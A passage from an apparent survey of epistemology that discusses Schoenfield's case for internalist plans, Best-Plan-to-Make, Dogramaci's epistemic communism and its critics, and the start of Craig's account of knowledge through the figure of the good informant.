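This can make a large difference. Suppose a correct signal is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the decoys will mislead Revere with probability *d*, and the group has a fallback plan worth 0.6. The lantern plan as worded is worth 1 whatever *d* is, because anyone who followed it exactly would always send the correct signal. What Revere will actually do is worth only 1 − *d*, so the group should adopt the lantern plan only if *d* is below 0.4. If *d* were 0.7, Hancock would still prefer the lantern plan, thinking it worth 1, but would get only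 0.3.

People expect Revere to act on how things appear to him, without first forming and consulting a belief about his own experience. So it doesn't matter here whether he can introspect how things appear to him. There is also nothing wrong with the original plan when decoys are unlikely, even though it is externalist. But Schoenfield thinks people should choose among such plans by looking at the internalist plans they will end up conforming to.

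### From the plan to the behaviour

Schoenfield's general argument has two premises:

- **Endorsement:** If you are planning in order to bring about something valuable, and you expect that making plan P will result in your conforming to plan P′, you should not make P unless you assign a relatively high expected value to conforming to P′.
- **Implementation:** For any plan P that you make, there is some internalist plan P′ that you should expect to conform to as a result of making P.

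Take any plan P that you might make to bring about something valuable. By Implementation, there is an internalist plan P′ that you should expect to end up conforming to. Provided you do expect what you should, Endorsement then tells you not to make P unless you assign a relatively high expected value to conforming to P′. Since P could have been any plan, this gives Schoenfield's conclusion:

- **E-Link:** When you are planning in order to bring about something valuable, then for any plan P there is some internalist plan P′ such that you should not make P unless you assign a relatively high expected value to conforming to P′.

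She assumes that when people plan what to believe, the valuable outcome is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. So before people plan to believe whatever a reliable process supports, they should ask how accurate their beliefs would be if they believed whatever *seemed* to them to be supported by one.

Endorsement is hard to deny, because it would be odd to stick to a plan while expecting bad results from making it. Implementation needs more defence, and Schoenfield relies on a 2002 argument by Ralph Wedgwood. Suppose a cook follows the rule of adding salt when the water boils. The boiling water gives her an experience of boiling water, which leads her to believe that the water is boiling, and that belief leads her to reach for the salt. In moving from the experience to the belief, she is already following another rule, which permits her to believe that the water is boiling when it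 looks that way and she has no special reason to distrust her eyes. The conditions in this rule are all internal. Wedgwood argues that whenever people follow a rule about the outside world, they do so by following a rule of this internal kind.

In *Internalism Re-explained*, Wedgwood restates his view and calls an everyday psychological explanation "fully articulated" if it includes every step that such explanations recognise. The step from the boiling water to the cook's experience is not reasoning, but the step from her experience to her belief is, and everyday psychology cannot break that step down any further. He therefore says that the experience guides her reasoning directly, while the water guides it only through the experience. She can still follow the rule to add salt when the water boils. Wedgwood uses this example against Pollock and Cruz's argument that nobody can follow a norm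 about what is in fact reliable, since their reasoning would also imply that nobody could follow the cook's rule.

Wedgwood argues that facts about what it is rational to believe must be able to guide people directly, and that rationality therefore depends only on internal facts. Schoenfield doubts that rationality has to guide people this way, and uses Wedgwood's account only to predict what they will do. If Billy throws a ball that breaks a window, and the breaking window scatters glass across the floor, you can predict whether the glass scatters better from whether the window breaks than from whether Billy throws the ball. Similarly, you can predict whether the cook will believe that the water is boiling better from how it looks to her than from whether it is boiling.

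### Scepticism and the colour of a wall

Schoenfield concludes that externalist plans have little advantage over internalist ones in dealing with scepticism. Sceptics point out that everything could seem the same to you even if the world were completely different. Externalists often answer that how things seem is not all that matters. If your senses are in fact reliable, you may trust them without first showing that a demon is unlikely to be deceiving you. But if you plan to believe whatever a reliable process supports, you should expect to believe whatever you judge such a process to support. You will then still be relying on how things seem, so anyone who was worried about that should still be worried.

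This doesn't refute the externalist's answer as a theory of knowledge. It could be true that people know they have hands if their senses are reliable, even if this doesn't help someone decide whether to trust her senses.

Schoenfield also argues that externalists must make an assumption that some of them hoped to avoid. Suppose you are about to walk into a room and look at the wall. If it looks red, many internalists say your evidence is that it appears red. On many of their views, you can then rationally believe that it is red only if it was already rational to think that a wall that appears red probably is red. Some followers of Williamson reply that if you come to know by looking that the wall is red, your evidence includes the fact that it is red, so you needed no earlier opinion about how often appearances mislead.

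Suppose that someone who holds this second view plans to believe that the wall is red if and only if she would thereby know it. She will form the belief in the same circumstances as someone who plans to believe it if the wall appears red and she has no reason for doubt. If the appearances are misleading, both will be fooled. So she can sensibly make her plan only if she already thinks that the wall will probably be red if it appears red, just as Revere's friends must think that decoys are unlikely. This doesn't show that her earlier opinion justifies her belief once she has looked.

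### Blaming people for what they believe

So far Schoenfield has not said that being rational, justified or blameworthy depends only on internal conditions. She then suggests how to argue for this in the case of blame. The argument assumes Dogramaci's proposal, on which she takes no stand, that people praise and blame one another's beliefs in order to change how others form them. It runs as follows:

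1. When blame works, the person makes a change that she can expect to lead to a different result if the same circumstances come up again. If you blame a colleague for arriving late to a meeting, you hope that next time she will set her alarm earlier.
2. So we should blame someone only if we want her to make a change of this kind.
3. Let P be the plan we want people to adopt, and suppose it is externalist. Let P′ be the internalist plan that people will conform to if they adopt P and try their utmost to follow it.
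4. Suppose someone violates P but conforms to P′. Adopting P and trying her utmost would lead her to do exactly what she has just done. The only change that she could expect to make a difference would be to adopt some other plan, or none.
5. But we want her to adopt P. So we should not blame her.

Schoenfield says that, by the same reasoning, we should not praise someone who conforms to P but violates P′. So whether we should praise or blame people depends on P′, which mentions only internal conditions, even if the plan we want them to have is externalist.

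The demon victim fits the argument well. Suppose our plan is for people to believe what they see to be so. The victim sees nothing, so he violates this plan, but he believes what he seems to see, as anyone trying to follow it would. Criticising him could only discourage him from trusting his senses. Norman's case is less clear. If we want people to use reliable methods, the internalist version of the plan is to use methods that they judge to be reliable. Norman violates it if he has no opinion about whether his hunches are reliable. If he rashly decides that they are, he conforms to it, yet most internalists would think his belief no more rational than before. To criticise him, they would need to say that he violated a separate plan for judging reliability.

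The fourth step is also doubtful for mistakes that people can learn from. A trainee radiologist may try her best and still misread a scan. If her supervisor criticises the reading, she can study more scans, and similar ones may then look different to her. She can expect this change to lead to a better result, and she has made it without giving up her plan. Schoenfield could reply that the trainee needs correction, not blame, but on the view Schoenfield borrows from Dogramaci, the two have much the same purpose. Even if the argument works, an externalist can say that it explains only why people like the demon victim have an excuse.

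### Whether this answers the challenge

E-Link supports a role for internalist plans, not internalism about rationality. Schoenfield says this herself, and she doesn't think people planning what to believe should mind. When you plan a holiday, you want to have a good time, and you care much less about whether you will deserve praise for how you carry out the plan. But someone who wants to know whether the demon victim is rational still has no answer. A reliabilist can accept E-Link in full, keep her theory of what makes beliefs rational, and add that people who want rational beliefs should still consider what they will end up doing when they try to get them.

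She may also question whether only internalist plans can play the role. Revere's friends need to evaluate his behaviour, and they could describe it without mentioning appearances. In the example, he will light one lantern if the British come by land without decoys or by sea with them, and two lanterns otherwise. This plan is externalist, he will conform to it, and it too is worth 1 − *d*. Schoenfield could answer that it matches his behaviour only because decoys are the only thing that can go wrong. If fog or a lying scout could also mislead him, the externalist description would need a clause for each. An internalist description would not, because anything that misleads him does so by affecting how things appear to him. This is a good reason to think about plans in internalist terms, but it shows only that such plans are more convenient and general, whereas the challenge was to explain why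 externalist norms could not play the role at all.

Another objection is that the last step before a belief might itself be an external condition. An externalist can say that when all goes well, the cook's belief is caused by a factive state, seeing that the water is boiling. Wedgwood replies with a case from Mark Johnston. A surgeon stimulates the brain of a patient who is awake, and the patient hallucinates dim spotlights in the ceiling. By chance there are real spotlights in the same places. When the surgeon stops, the patient sees the real ones and notices no change. Because she is disposed to form almost exactly the same beliefs throughout, Wedgwood infers that some mental state is present throughout and causes them. Disjunctivists say that all her states before and after have in common is that in each she is either seeing or hallucinating. Wedgwood answers that this explains nothing,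 because any two states share an either-or description of that kind, including being in agony and listening to beautiful music.

Schoenfield's argument does not depend on Wedgwood's explanation of the patient's behaviour. Disjunctivists who reject that explanation still agree that the patient will believe there are spotlights whether she is seeing or hallucinating, so they should also agree that anyone planning for her has to consider both cases.

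The prediction relies on folk psychology, the everyday theory that people use to explain one another, and folk psychology could change. Schoenfield, quoting a suspicion of Srinivasan's, suggests that our explanations may stop at non-factive states only because people tacitly presume those states are transparent to them. She imagines Martians who assume they can never be wrong about medium-sized objects in front of them. They are mistaken, since they could end up as brains in vats just as we could. But they would explain a Martian's belief that there is a tree by mentioning the tree, and they might not even have a word for merely seeming to see one. An internalist should still say that a Martian in a vat is rational. So it is hard to see how the stopping point of our own explanations could settle what rationality requires, as Wedgwood's argument seems to need.

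Schoenfield thinks the Martians don't undermine her argument. People can only make plans using their beliefs about what those plans will lead to, and the Martians would use theirs. She says that if our psychology changed, internalist plans might no longer have a role in planning what to believe. This seems to concede too much, because the Martians would in effect be assuming that *d* is zero and would adopt some bad plans as a result. Internalist plans would still affect how well their planning went, whether or not they had the words to describe such plans.

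A follower of Descartes may object to an argument based on psychology, on the grounds that we should work out what to believe without assuming anything about the world. Schoenfield replies that nobody can plan without such assumptions, because a plan, unlike a hope, requires you to expect that settling on something will affect what you later think or do.

### The best plan to make

Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015) considers whether the same idea could explain what rationality is. She compares two proposals, which both start from an ideally rational planner who has no information about the world yet and wants beliefs to be accurate. **Best-Plan-to-Follow** holds that the rational plan is the one that would lead to the greatest expected accuracy if someone followed it. **Best-Plan-to-Make** holds that it is the one that would do so if someone made it, whether or not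 she followed it. For example, the best holiday to have might be a trip to the moon, but planning one would probably lead to a week of brooding at home.

The proposals seem to disagree about a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that lack of oxygen impairs people's reasoning at her altitude, so that their judgements about fuel are right only half the time. The warning has no bearing on how much fuel there is, so the best plan to follow is to ignore it and believe whatever the gauges and maps actually support. But if she makes that plan, she will believe whatever she *thinks* they support.

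Suppose that the gauges and maps settle the question, and that she becomes certain of whatever answer she reaches. On the measure of inaccuracy used for the clock, the plan to ignore the warning would score a perfect 0 if she followed it. But if she makes that plan, she will be certain of the wrong answer half the time, so making it has an expected score of 1. Planning to be 50% confident has an expected score of 0.5. Best-Plan-to-Make therefore recommends 50% confidence, which many philosophers think is the rational response. It does so without requiring that people can always follow the norms of rationality, since the only problem it identifies with planning to ignore the warning is that another plan can be expected to work out better.

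Schafer finds much of this attractive, but he worries that it may face some of the familiar objections to rule consequentialism. Rule consequentialism is the theory that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if people accepted them. Schafer doesn't say which objections, and adds that the worry depends on how ambitious the account is. One common objection is that a rule can be useful to accept and still give the wrong answer in a particular case.

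An everyday example in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* could cause this sort of trouble. Someone who always runs half an hour late and wants to leave at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10. Now suppose a forecaster knows that she always ends up ten percentage points more confident than she planned to be. If the rest of her evidence supports 70% confidence in rain, the best plan to make is to be 60% confident. Best-Plan-to-Make then seems to imply that 60% is the rational level of confidence, although she expects 70% to be more accurate. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* raises a similar problem. Suppose your evidence plainly entails a claim, but you also learn that God will make all your other beliefs true if you deny it. The best plan to make might be to deny it, which seems irrational. As with Horowitz's salamanders, the plan with the best results recommends a belief that the evidence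 does not support.

The argument about Revere avoids the forecaster's problem because it evaluates plans by the behaviour they lead to, without treating the wording of the best plan as the standard of rationality. On Schoenfield's account of blame, nobody should criticise the forecaster for being 70% confident, since the plan was meant to produce that confidence.

The two proposals also may not disagree. Topey points out in *Best Laid Plans* that Best-Plan-to-Follow has to exclude rules that people cannot expect to succeed in following, or it would require everyone to be certain of every truth. For the remaining rules, planning to follow one has the same expected accuracy as following it. If someone plans to follow a rule she cannot follow, she will end up conforming to some other rule. She can conform to that other rule by trying to follow the harder one, so Best-Plan-to-Follow already includes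 it among the options. On this reasoning, the forecaster can be 70% confident, because she can get there by aiming at 60%.

Topey concludes that the proposals always recommend the same rule, provided they concern the same kind of believer. If the pilot could be certain that her reasoning was flawless, both would recommend believing what the gauges support. If she has our limitations, neither would recommend this. The disagreement is over how idealised a believer we should have in mind, and the same question arises about Revere. For someone whom no decoy could fool, the lantern plan would be worth 1 whatever the British did. Topey mentions that an externalist could imagine believers with some magical way of responding to information they do not have. People planning their own beliefs have good reason to consider believers who can be fooled, because they can be fooled themselves. It is less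 obvious that they must do so when they are judging someone else and know about decoys that she cannot see.

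## Calling beliefs irrational to keep people reasoning alike

Most judgements of rationality are about other people, many of whom never hear them. Dogramaci asks what good these judgements do. He proposes that people call one another's beliefs irrational to keep everyone reasoning by the same rules, so that they can safely take one another's word. He calls this view epistemic communism.

### Four puzzling verdicts

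Dogramaci assumes that people want true beliefs about whatever interests them, and that calling beliefs rational or irrational is useful only because it helps people get them. This mostly fits what people say, since they usually call a belief irrational when someone strays from the truth. But many of them also criticise Norman, even though they know he is reliable, and approve of the demon victim, even though they know he is wrong about nearly everything around him. Both verdicts look counterproductive if the aim is truth.

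Deductive reasoning produces a similar pair of cases. Rami, a character Dogramaci adapts from an example of Paul Boghossian's, infers Fermat's Last Theorem in a single step from an elementary axiom of arithmetic, just as other people infer that the streets are wet from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet". Rami's inference is valid, because the theorem must be true if the axiom is, yet many people would call his conclusion irrational. The logician Gottlob Frege reasoned about sets using his Basic Law V, a principle that seemed obvious until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Frege's inferences were invalid, but few people would say he was irrational to make them at the time.

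Most people never think about whether their inferences are valid, so it is hard to distinguish them from Rami by saying that they can see that their inferences are valid and he can't. If someone asked Rami to prove that his rule is valid, he could use the rule in the proof. We would have to do much the same to defend our own most basic rules.

Dogramaci denies that the puzzle depends on far-fetched examples. He mentions the mathematician John Nash, who in the film *A Beautiful Mind* reasons brilliantly about spy codes he is hallucinating. Dogramaci thinks we aren't tempted to call Nash's beliefs irrational. This is not his best example, since plenty of people do call delusions irrational.

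### Whether people really criticise reliable believers

The nearest experimental evidence is about knowledge. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave undergraduates at Rutgers several stories based on Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, who can tell the exact temperature but is unaware of this ability. In one version he gets it from a falling rock, and in another from well-meaning scientists sent by the elders of his community. The students said whether he really knows the temperature or only believes it. In the rock version, students of East Asian descent were more likely than those of Western descent to say he only believes it.

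Later research found that three patterns in how people attribute knowledge were similar in three East Asian cultures and the United States. Researchers still disagree about whether intuitions like these vary between groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, an exchange on Daily Nous, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich argue that the case for stability relies on a selective sample of the studies, and that the literature as a whole shows significant variation.

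None of these studies directly tests the verdict that Norman is irrational. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, your belief about the time is reasonable, but most philosophers deny that you know it. Likewise, a student who says that Truetemp only believes, and doesn't know, what the temperature is may still think his belief is reasonable. Dogramaci says that the puzzle remains as long as many people feel any temptation to criticise someone they know to be reliable. He also thinks variation in people's verdicts fits his wider view that our rules for forming beliefs are partly a matter of convention.

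### From criticism to trust

Suppose a gambler believes, after a run of losses, that his luck is due to turn, and you tell him this is irrational. He drops the belief, loses again the following week, and decides that now his luck must turn. He has missed your point, because you were criticising how he draws conclusions from runs of losses. Dogramaci infers that when people evaluate a belief, they are implicitly evaluating the rule the believer used to form it. This also explains why a man's disbelief in global warming may be irrational while his young and very sheltered child's, which has a different basis, is not.

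These rules, like the rules of grammar, need not be ones that anybody could state. Dogramaci is interested in basic rules, which people follow without relying on another rule. Trusting a particular newspaper is not basic, because people trust it by following more general rules about evidence.

He then makes two claims about how evaluation affects behaviour, adapted from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. People tend to approve of the rules they follow, and their praise and criticism tend to make others follow those rules too. The person they criticise need not be present. If a friend tells you that Smith's conspiracy theory is irrational, she makes you less likely to reason as Smith does, and more tactfully than if she had criticised you.

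Giving people evidence is not enough to change their basic rules. You can talk someone out of trusting a tabloid by showing her its mistakes. But if her fault is that she draws conclusions from too little data, she will apply the same hasty rule to whatever you show her. Dogramaci thinks that changing a basic rule takes "a more brutish kind of force", which an evaluative word like "irrational" has and a descriptive one like "unreliable" lacks. The contrast may be less sharp than this, since "unreliable" is also a criticism. He does not claim that social pressure is the only reason people reason alike. Some basic rules may be innate, but people still make slips in following them, and they notice other people's biases more easily than their own.

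Once people share rules, each can serve as an epistemic surrogate for the others, reporting the belief they would have formed from the same evidence. Unless you are a radical sceptic, you already trust your own rules, so if you know that someone else follows them too, you have the same reason to trust her conclusions. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, compare such a community to parallel processors. If a surrogate has checked whether Bob is in his office, you can trust her report as much as if you had looked yourself. If Andrew Wiles announces that he has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, you can believe it without working through the proof.

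People who share rules can still mislead each other. They can lie, and even honest surrogates can mislead if they pass on only their conclusions. In Dogramaci's example, early polls support the conclusion that a woman will win a nomination, and later polls support the conclusion that a black candidate will. Someone who had heard only the two conclusions might infer that a black woman will win, when in fact the early polls favoured Hillary Clinton and the later ones Barack Obama.

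### Free riders and converts

Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, object that people would have little motive to keep such a system going. Correcting other people takes time away from your own projects, and you benefit from a community with shared rules whether or not you help to maintain it. If everyone reasons this way, people will stop correcting each other.

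Tebben and Waterman suggest that a market solves the problem. They argue that testimony is an excludable good, meaning that its owner can withhold it from people who give nothing in return. Someone with a reputation for correcting errors can ask for more in return for her testimony, because she evidently uses the right rules. People will also bring her their own testimony in the hope of getting her opinion of it.

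Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, doubt both the problem and the solution. Evaluating a belief may take almost no effort. If someone tells you that Zargon created the universe out of a pizza in less than a day, you reject it at once, and they may know you will before you speak. To evaluate their beliefs about the chemistry of carbohydrates in pizza, you might have to go back to college. How much evaluation of each kind a community needs is an empirical question.

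As for the market, courts do pay expert witnesses, but for using methods that most people don't share. Once you have told one person something, it is also hard to keep it from others. And someone known as a good critic may find that people mostly bring her poorly thought-out ideas. Graham and colleagues suggest that people may instead criticise one another to gain influence or status, or because they have absorbed a social norm of doing so. These motives seem more realistic than payment, since most people will complain about someone else's silly beliefs without being paid.

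Tebben and Waterman's second objection is that communism "alienates" people from their own rules. Suppose Abigail criticises Barney until he adopts her basic rules. On Dogramaci's account, she has pressured him into changing without giving him any reason to. Tebben and Waterman conclude that Barney has no reason to accept the beliefs he forms with his new rules, or to trust other people who use those rules.

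Graham and colleagues reply that how someone came to have a rule is a separate question from whether it now gives him reasons. Dogramaci holds that people rationally believe that their own actual rules are reliable. Abigail's rules are now Barney's actual rules, so he can rationally rely on them.

This makes it too easy for Barney to have reasons. If a cult had pressured him into adopting its rules, those would be his actual rules, and by the same reasoning he would be entitled to trust them. Dogramaci needs to be able to call the cult's rules irrational. He could say that only the correct rules give people reasons, however people come to have them, but he would then have to explain what makes rules correct. A group's sharing them cannot be enough, because the cult's members share theirs.

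### Why not simply trust reliable people

One possible objection is that it would be better to encourage people like Norman than to criticise them, since anyone who knows he is reliable can rationally take his word. Dogramaci answers that we should consider which system of trust would take the least effort to set up. Before you can trust Norman, you or someone you already trust must check his reports by finding out independently about the things he reports on. A community that checked everybody like this would get little benefit from testimony. Having everyone use the same rules takes much less effort.

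*Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning* (Dogramaci 2013) develops the point with an imaginary team of mathematicians who want to prove as many interesting results as they can with as little effort as possible. One member, Peirce, habitually believes a formula known as Peirce's Law without any argument. According to this law, if "if p then q" implies p, then p is true. This is a logical truth, but not an obvious one. The others cannot tell Peirce's announcement from a wild guess until someone proves the law in steps they all accept. Since they need that proof anyway, his shortcut saves them no effort, and they do better to discourage it.

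The same explanation applies to Rami, but it doesn't require anyone to waste a reliable source. If we discover that Norman's visions are accurate, we can tell him. He can then treat them as evidence and reason from their track record, as our own rules allow.

The demon victim already follows the rules we want people to follow, so criticising his reasoning would serve no purpose. The best way to make him a useful surrogate is to tell him that his evidence is misleading.

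Frege fits neither explanation neatly. Nobody had given him misleading evidence, and the fault lay in his rule. A communist could say that his rule was one that other people found just as natural, so that he was still in step with them. The verdicts would then follow a simple pattern:

| Believer | Is he in step with other people's rules? | Does his method lead to the truth? | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
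| Norman | No | Yes | Irrational |
| Demon victim | Yes | No | Rational |
| Rami | No | Yes | Irrational |
| Frege | Yes, at the time | Not always | Rational |

But Dogramaci and Horowitz think it plausible that every rational rule is also reliable. To still count Frege as rational, they would have to say that a rule can be reliable enough without being valid, perhaps because Basic Law V rarely leads to false conclusions outside unusual cases.

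A more general worry is that an argument about systems that take little effort to use doesn't explain why people criticise Norman even when they have been told that he is reliable and so don't need to check. Dogramaci would answer that exceptions complicate the practice without much benefit. In *Communist Conventions* he considers someone who everyone knows will never give testimony, and says that it is still simpler to hold him to the usual rules. This is a reasonable guess about how habits of criticism work, but it also means that the verdict on Norman may be a side effect of a useful habit and have no use in his case.

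### Same rules, different evidence

Internalists will welcome Dogramaci's verdict on the demon victim, but it depends on distinguishing between following a rule and having good evidence. He writes that "'rational' is not used to evaluate evidence". He also treats perceptual experiences as the evidence on which people base their perceptual beliefs, which an externalist need not accept.

Suppose you and the demon victim both believe there is a cup on the table. If your evidence is that you seem to see a cup, he has the same evidence and has followed the same rule, so he is as rational as you are. But if your evidence includes the fact that the cup is there, as followers of Williamson would say, the victim lacks that evidence. If the shared rule is to believe what you see to be so, he has not followed it. He has made what Dogramaci calls a performance error, like a fluent speaker who accepts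 the rules of grammar but garbles a sentence, and Dogramaci allows people to criticise such errors as irrational. The same purpose, combined with a different view of evidence, therefore gives the externalist verdict.

The idea of surrogacy gives some support to Dogramaci's choice. You want a surrogate to believe what you would have believed in her place, and in the victim's place you would have believed in the cup. Criticising him would also do no good, for the reason Schoenfield gives in her argument about blame. An externalist can reply that these are good reasons to excuse the victim, but that excusing him is different from calling his belief rational.

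Dogramaci's explanation of Norman also differs from the usual internalist one, which appeals to Norman's own perspective. Dogramaci says the trouble is that other people don't form beliefs as Norman does. The two explanations have different implications for Goldman's world of clairvoyance waves, where people form beliefs in the same way and those beliefs seem justified.

Dogramaci's view of the word "rational" makes it difficult for him to agree. He argues in *Communist Conventions* that if aliens all reasoned as Peirce does, they might use a word that sounds like our "rational" for reasoning that way, but our own word would still not apply. He thinks we best keep people reasoning alike by insisting that our rules are rational for everyone, everywhere, so anyone tempted to call the aliens rational has slipped into using the aliens' word. By the same reasoning, the clairvoyants' beliefs are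 irrational in our sense. This is hard to accept, because someone who calls the clairvoyants perfectly rational doesn't seem to be using the word in a different sense.

Reliability also matters. If everyone in a community formed beliefs by wishful thinking, they would be excellent surrogates for one another but would constantly mislead one another. Dogramaci therefore says that people must coordinate on rules that are in fact sound. An externalist could adopt this and say that a belief is rational if it comes from a shared rule that is reliable in our world. That would resemble Goldman's early suggestion, with the added condition that the rule be shared. It would count the demon victim as rational while still making rationality depend on reliability.

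Dogramaci also disagrees with the internalists who argue from planning and guidance. Pollock and Schafer think we use the concept of rationality to regulate our own beliefs, and Roger White says that a serious inquirer asks whether she would be justified in believing something. Dogramaci thinks this misdescribes deliberation. If you want to know whether there is alien life, you ask what telescopes and radio signals have shown, how many planets are hospitable, and whether such data reliably indicate life. Once you have answers, you don't need to ask what it is rational to believe. If you learn that your evidence is unreliable, that alone is enough to make you reconsider. He allows exceptions, such as a juror who has to decide whether a doubt is reasonable.

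The exceptions may be more common than Dogramaci suggests. A careful inquirer also has to decide when she has enough evidence to make up her mind. Even if she knows that her data are 90% reliable, she may wonder whether 90% is good enough. Dogramaci thinks that our rules set a balance between speed and caution, and that people criticise one another for getting it wrong. Presumably some people also ask whether they have got it wrong themselves.

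### One rational response to each body of evidence

Surrogacy works only if you can predict that a rational person would respond to her evidence as you would. Dogramaci and Horowitz use this to argue for uniqueness, the view that two people with the same total evidence cannot rationally hold different beliefs. Permissivists think they sometimes can. Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden independently give a similar argument for uniqueness.

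Dogramaci and Horowitz argue that uniqueness is part of the best explanation of why it is worth encouraging people to be rational. They consider three rival explanations. The first is that we want people to be consistent, but we criticise conspiracy theorists even when they are perfectly consistent, and it is hard to see what we would gain from their consistency. The second is that rationality has no further use, which they regard as a last resort for explaining such a widespread practice. The third is that encouraging rationality simply makes beliefs more reliable, which they think is on the right track but does not explain the criticism of Norman. Surrogacy is a better explanation, and it requires uniqueness. If rational people could respond differently to the same evidence, you could not infer from someone's rationality that you would have reached the same conclusion.

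They consider an "elitist permissivist", who trusts only people who share her own rules but is willing to call some outsiders rational too. They make three replies:

- People don't in fact separate the two judgements. If you stop trusting your sister about politics, you also say that a television channel has brainwashed her.
- It would be inefficient to keep track of which people are trustworthy and, separately, which are rational.
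- It would be mysterious why the elitist bothers to praise outsiders whose word she won't take.

The sister is a persuasive example, but other examples point the opposite way. Two historians may draw different conclusions from the same few documents and call each other's view reasonable without simply adopting it. Their practice also suggests an answer to the third reply. A historian who calls another's view reasonable means that she isn't a crank and that her arguments deserve a hearing. This is useful to know about someone even if you won't take her conclusions on trust, and may be worth the trouble of keeping two lists.

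Permissivists can also appeal to William James's point that there are two epistemic goals, believing truths and avoiding errors, which people may weigh differently. Suppose you believe something only when your evidence makes it at least 95% likely, while a colleague requires only 80%. If her evidence makes it 85% likely that a bridge is safe, she will tell you it is, but you would have suspended judgement on the same evidence. Dogramaci and Horowitz say that if you won't take her word, you shouldn't call her rational. If you do take her word, you must accept that you could weigh the two goals as she does. You would then have to accept that a single person may choose between different responses to the same evidence, which many permissivists deny.

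This seems to expect the word "rational" to convey too much. You could call your colleague rational, remember that she is bold, and ask her how likely the bridge is to be safe. If she says 85%, you have all the information you need. A moderate permissivist could add that surrogates are still very useful if their confidence differs by only a few percentage points.

Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that uniqueness would make testimony even more useful. They deny that a stricter standard is much harder to follow. If a company required one particular model of khaki trousers, its employees would have to search the shops for it, but finding the right degree of confidence requires no such search. You can work out what some evidence supports by asking what you would believe if you had it. And even if few people meet a high standard, it may be worth having, just as a teacher who rarely gives an A+ may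 get better essays.

That last point may justify aiming for uniqueness, but the argument was supposed to explain a practice people already have, and a practice can be valuable without being the most valuable one possible. Uniqueness also wouldn't decide between internalism and externalism. It implies that people with the same evidence should get the same verdict, but leaves open whether the demon victim has the same evidence as you.

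### Whether the rational rules have anything in common

If the purpose of the word "rational" is to keep people in step, it may not matter much which rules they share. Dogramaci concludes that there is probably no deep explanation of why our rules are the rational ones. He argues for this only in the case of deduction, though he favours extending it:

1. A set of deductive rules serves the community well if it is sound, so that it permits only valid inferences, and complete, so that it is enough to derive whatever follows logically.
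2. Many different sets are sound and complete. Some systems of logic, for example, take Peirce's Law as an axiom.
3. So our set is one of many that would have served equally well, and its selection was arbitrary.
4. Few such sets have a unifying property, meaning one that belongs to all and only the rules in the set and explains why they are rational.
5. So it would be a fluke if our set had one.

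Nobody made the arbitrary selection deliberately. Dogramaci compares it to the dance that honeybees use to tell one another where to find food. That dance evolved, but another would have worked just as well. He finds the fourth step plausible but admits that he has no further argument for it and that the conclusion is only probable.

Reliabilists and many internalists agree that rational beliefs share a feature that makes them rational, but disagree about what it is. If Dogramaci is right, there is no such feature, and we can only list the rational rules. Whether people who are internally alike are always equally rational would then depend on which rules are on the list, and neither side could defend its verdicts by explaining what makes beliefs rational.

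DeWitt, in *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, accepts for the sake of argument that calling beliefs irrational has the purpose Dogramaci describes, but denies that other sets of rules would serve it equally well. People easily infer q from p and "if p then q", but find it very hard to see without a proof that Peirce's Law holds. Given the minds we have, our rules are better for coordinating us. Dogramaci anticipates this objection and says he is considering only the rules' intrinsic features. DeWitt asks why we should ignore psychology, and suggests that Dogramaci does so because he thinks psychological facts could not supply a unifying property, since they are contingent and don't seem to be the kind of thing that could justify a rule.

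DeWitt answers with a proposal based on work by David Enoch and Joshua Schechter, who hold that a basic rule is justified if we cannot do without it in some project that rationality requires of us, such as planning for different possible situations. The property DeWitt proposes is that of being the set of rules that actual human beings need for all such projects. The word "actual" deals with the worry about contingency. If people had evolved with different minds, they would have needed different rules, but our set would still be the one that actual human beings need. The property also seems to count in favor of our rules, so it might explain why they are rational.

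Martians with different minds might need a different set of rules, and DeWitt agrees that no single property would unify the two sets in Dogramaci's strict sense. But both would have the more general property of being indispensable to some kind of creature for its required projects. He compares this to how scarlet things and crimson things are all red.

DeWitt's reply shows that a communist can consistently think our rules have a unifying property, but not that they have one, since Enoch and Schechter may be wrong. Externalists are unlikely to be satisfied with this property, because a rule could be indispensable to creatures like us and still often lead us to false beliefs. A reliabilist would want to know whether it does before calling it rational.

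## Picking out people whose word can be taken

People often have to decide whose word to take without knowing whether they share any rules with the speaker. Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) traces the concept of knowledge to this need. Someone who asks a question wants the right answer, and it doesn't seem to matter to her whether the speaker can defend it. This looks promising for externalists, but it concerns knowledge. Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden have since made a similar proposal about rational belief, but it favours neither side.

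### The lookout in the tree

Craig observed that every known language seems to have a natural equivalent of "know", and inferred that the word meets some very general human need. *Epistemic Authority in Context* (Cassidy-Brinn 2011) divides Craig's method into four steps. Craig first guesses what need the concept meets, then works out what conditions a concept would have to include to meet it, and then combines these into a single concept. Finally, he compares the result with our own concept of knowledge, using intuitions about cases to test the guess.

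Imagine a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face and differ in their skills. One of them wants to know whether a tiger is coming. She could climb a tree and look, but it is quicker and safer to ask someone who is already up there. Craig's guess is that people in her position would need a way to pick out good informants. As Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, set out his account, a good informant on some question:

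- is as likely to be right as the inquirer's present needs require;
- is honest;
- can get the inquirer to believe the answer;
- is within the inquirer's reach here and now;
- speaks in a way the inquirer can understand;
- has some feature by which the inquirer can recognise a good informant on that question.

Being at the top of a tree is a feature of this last kind when the question is about tigers. Craig offers the list as a description of a typical case, not a definition, and people will tolerate departures from it as long as the concept remains useful.

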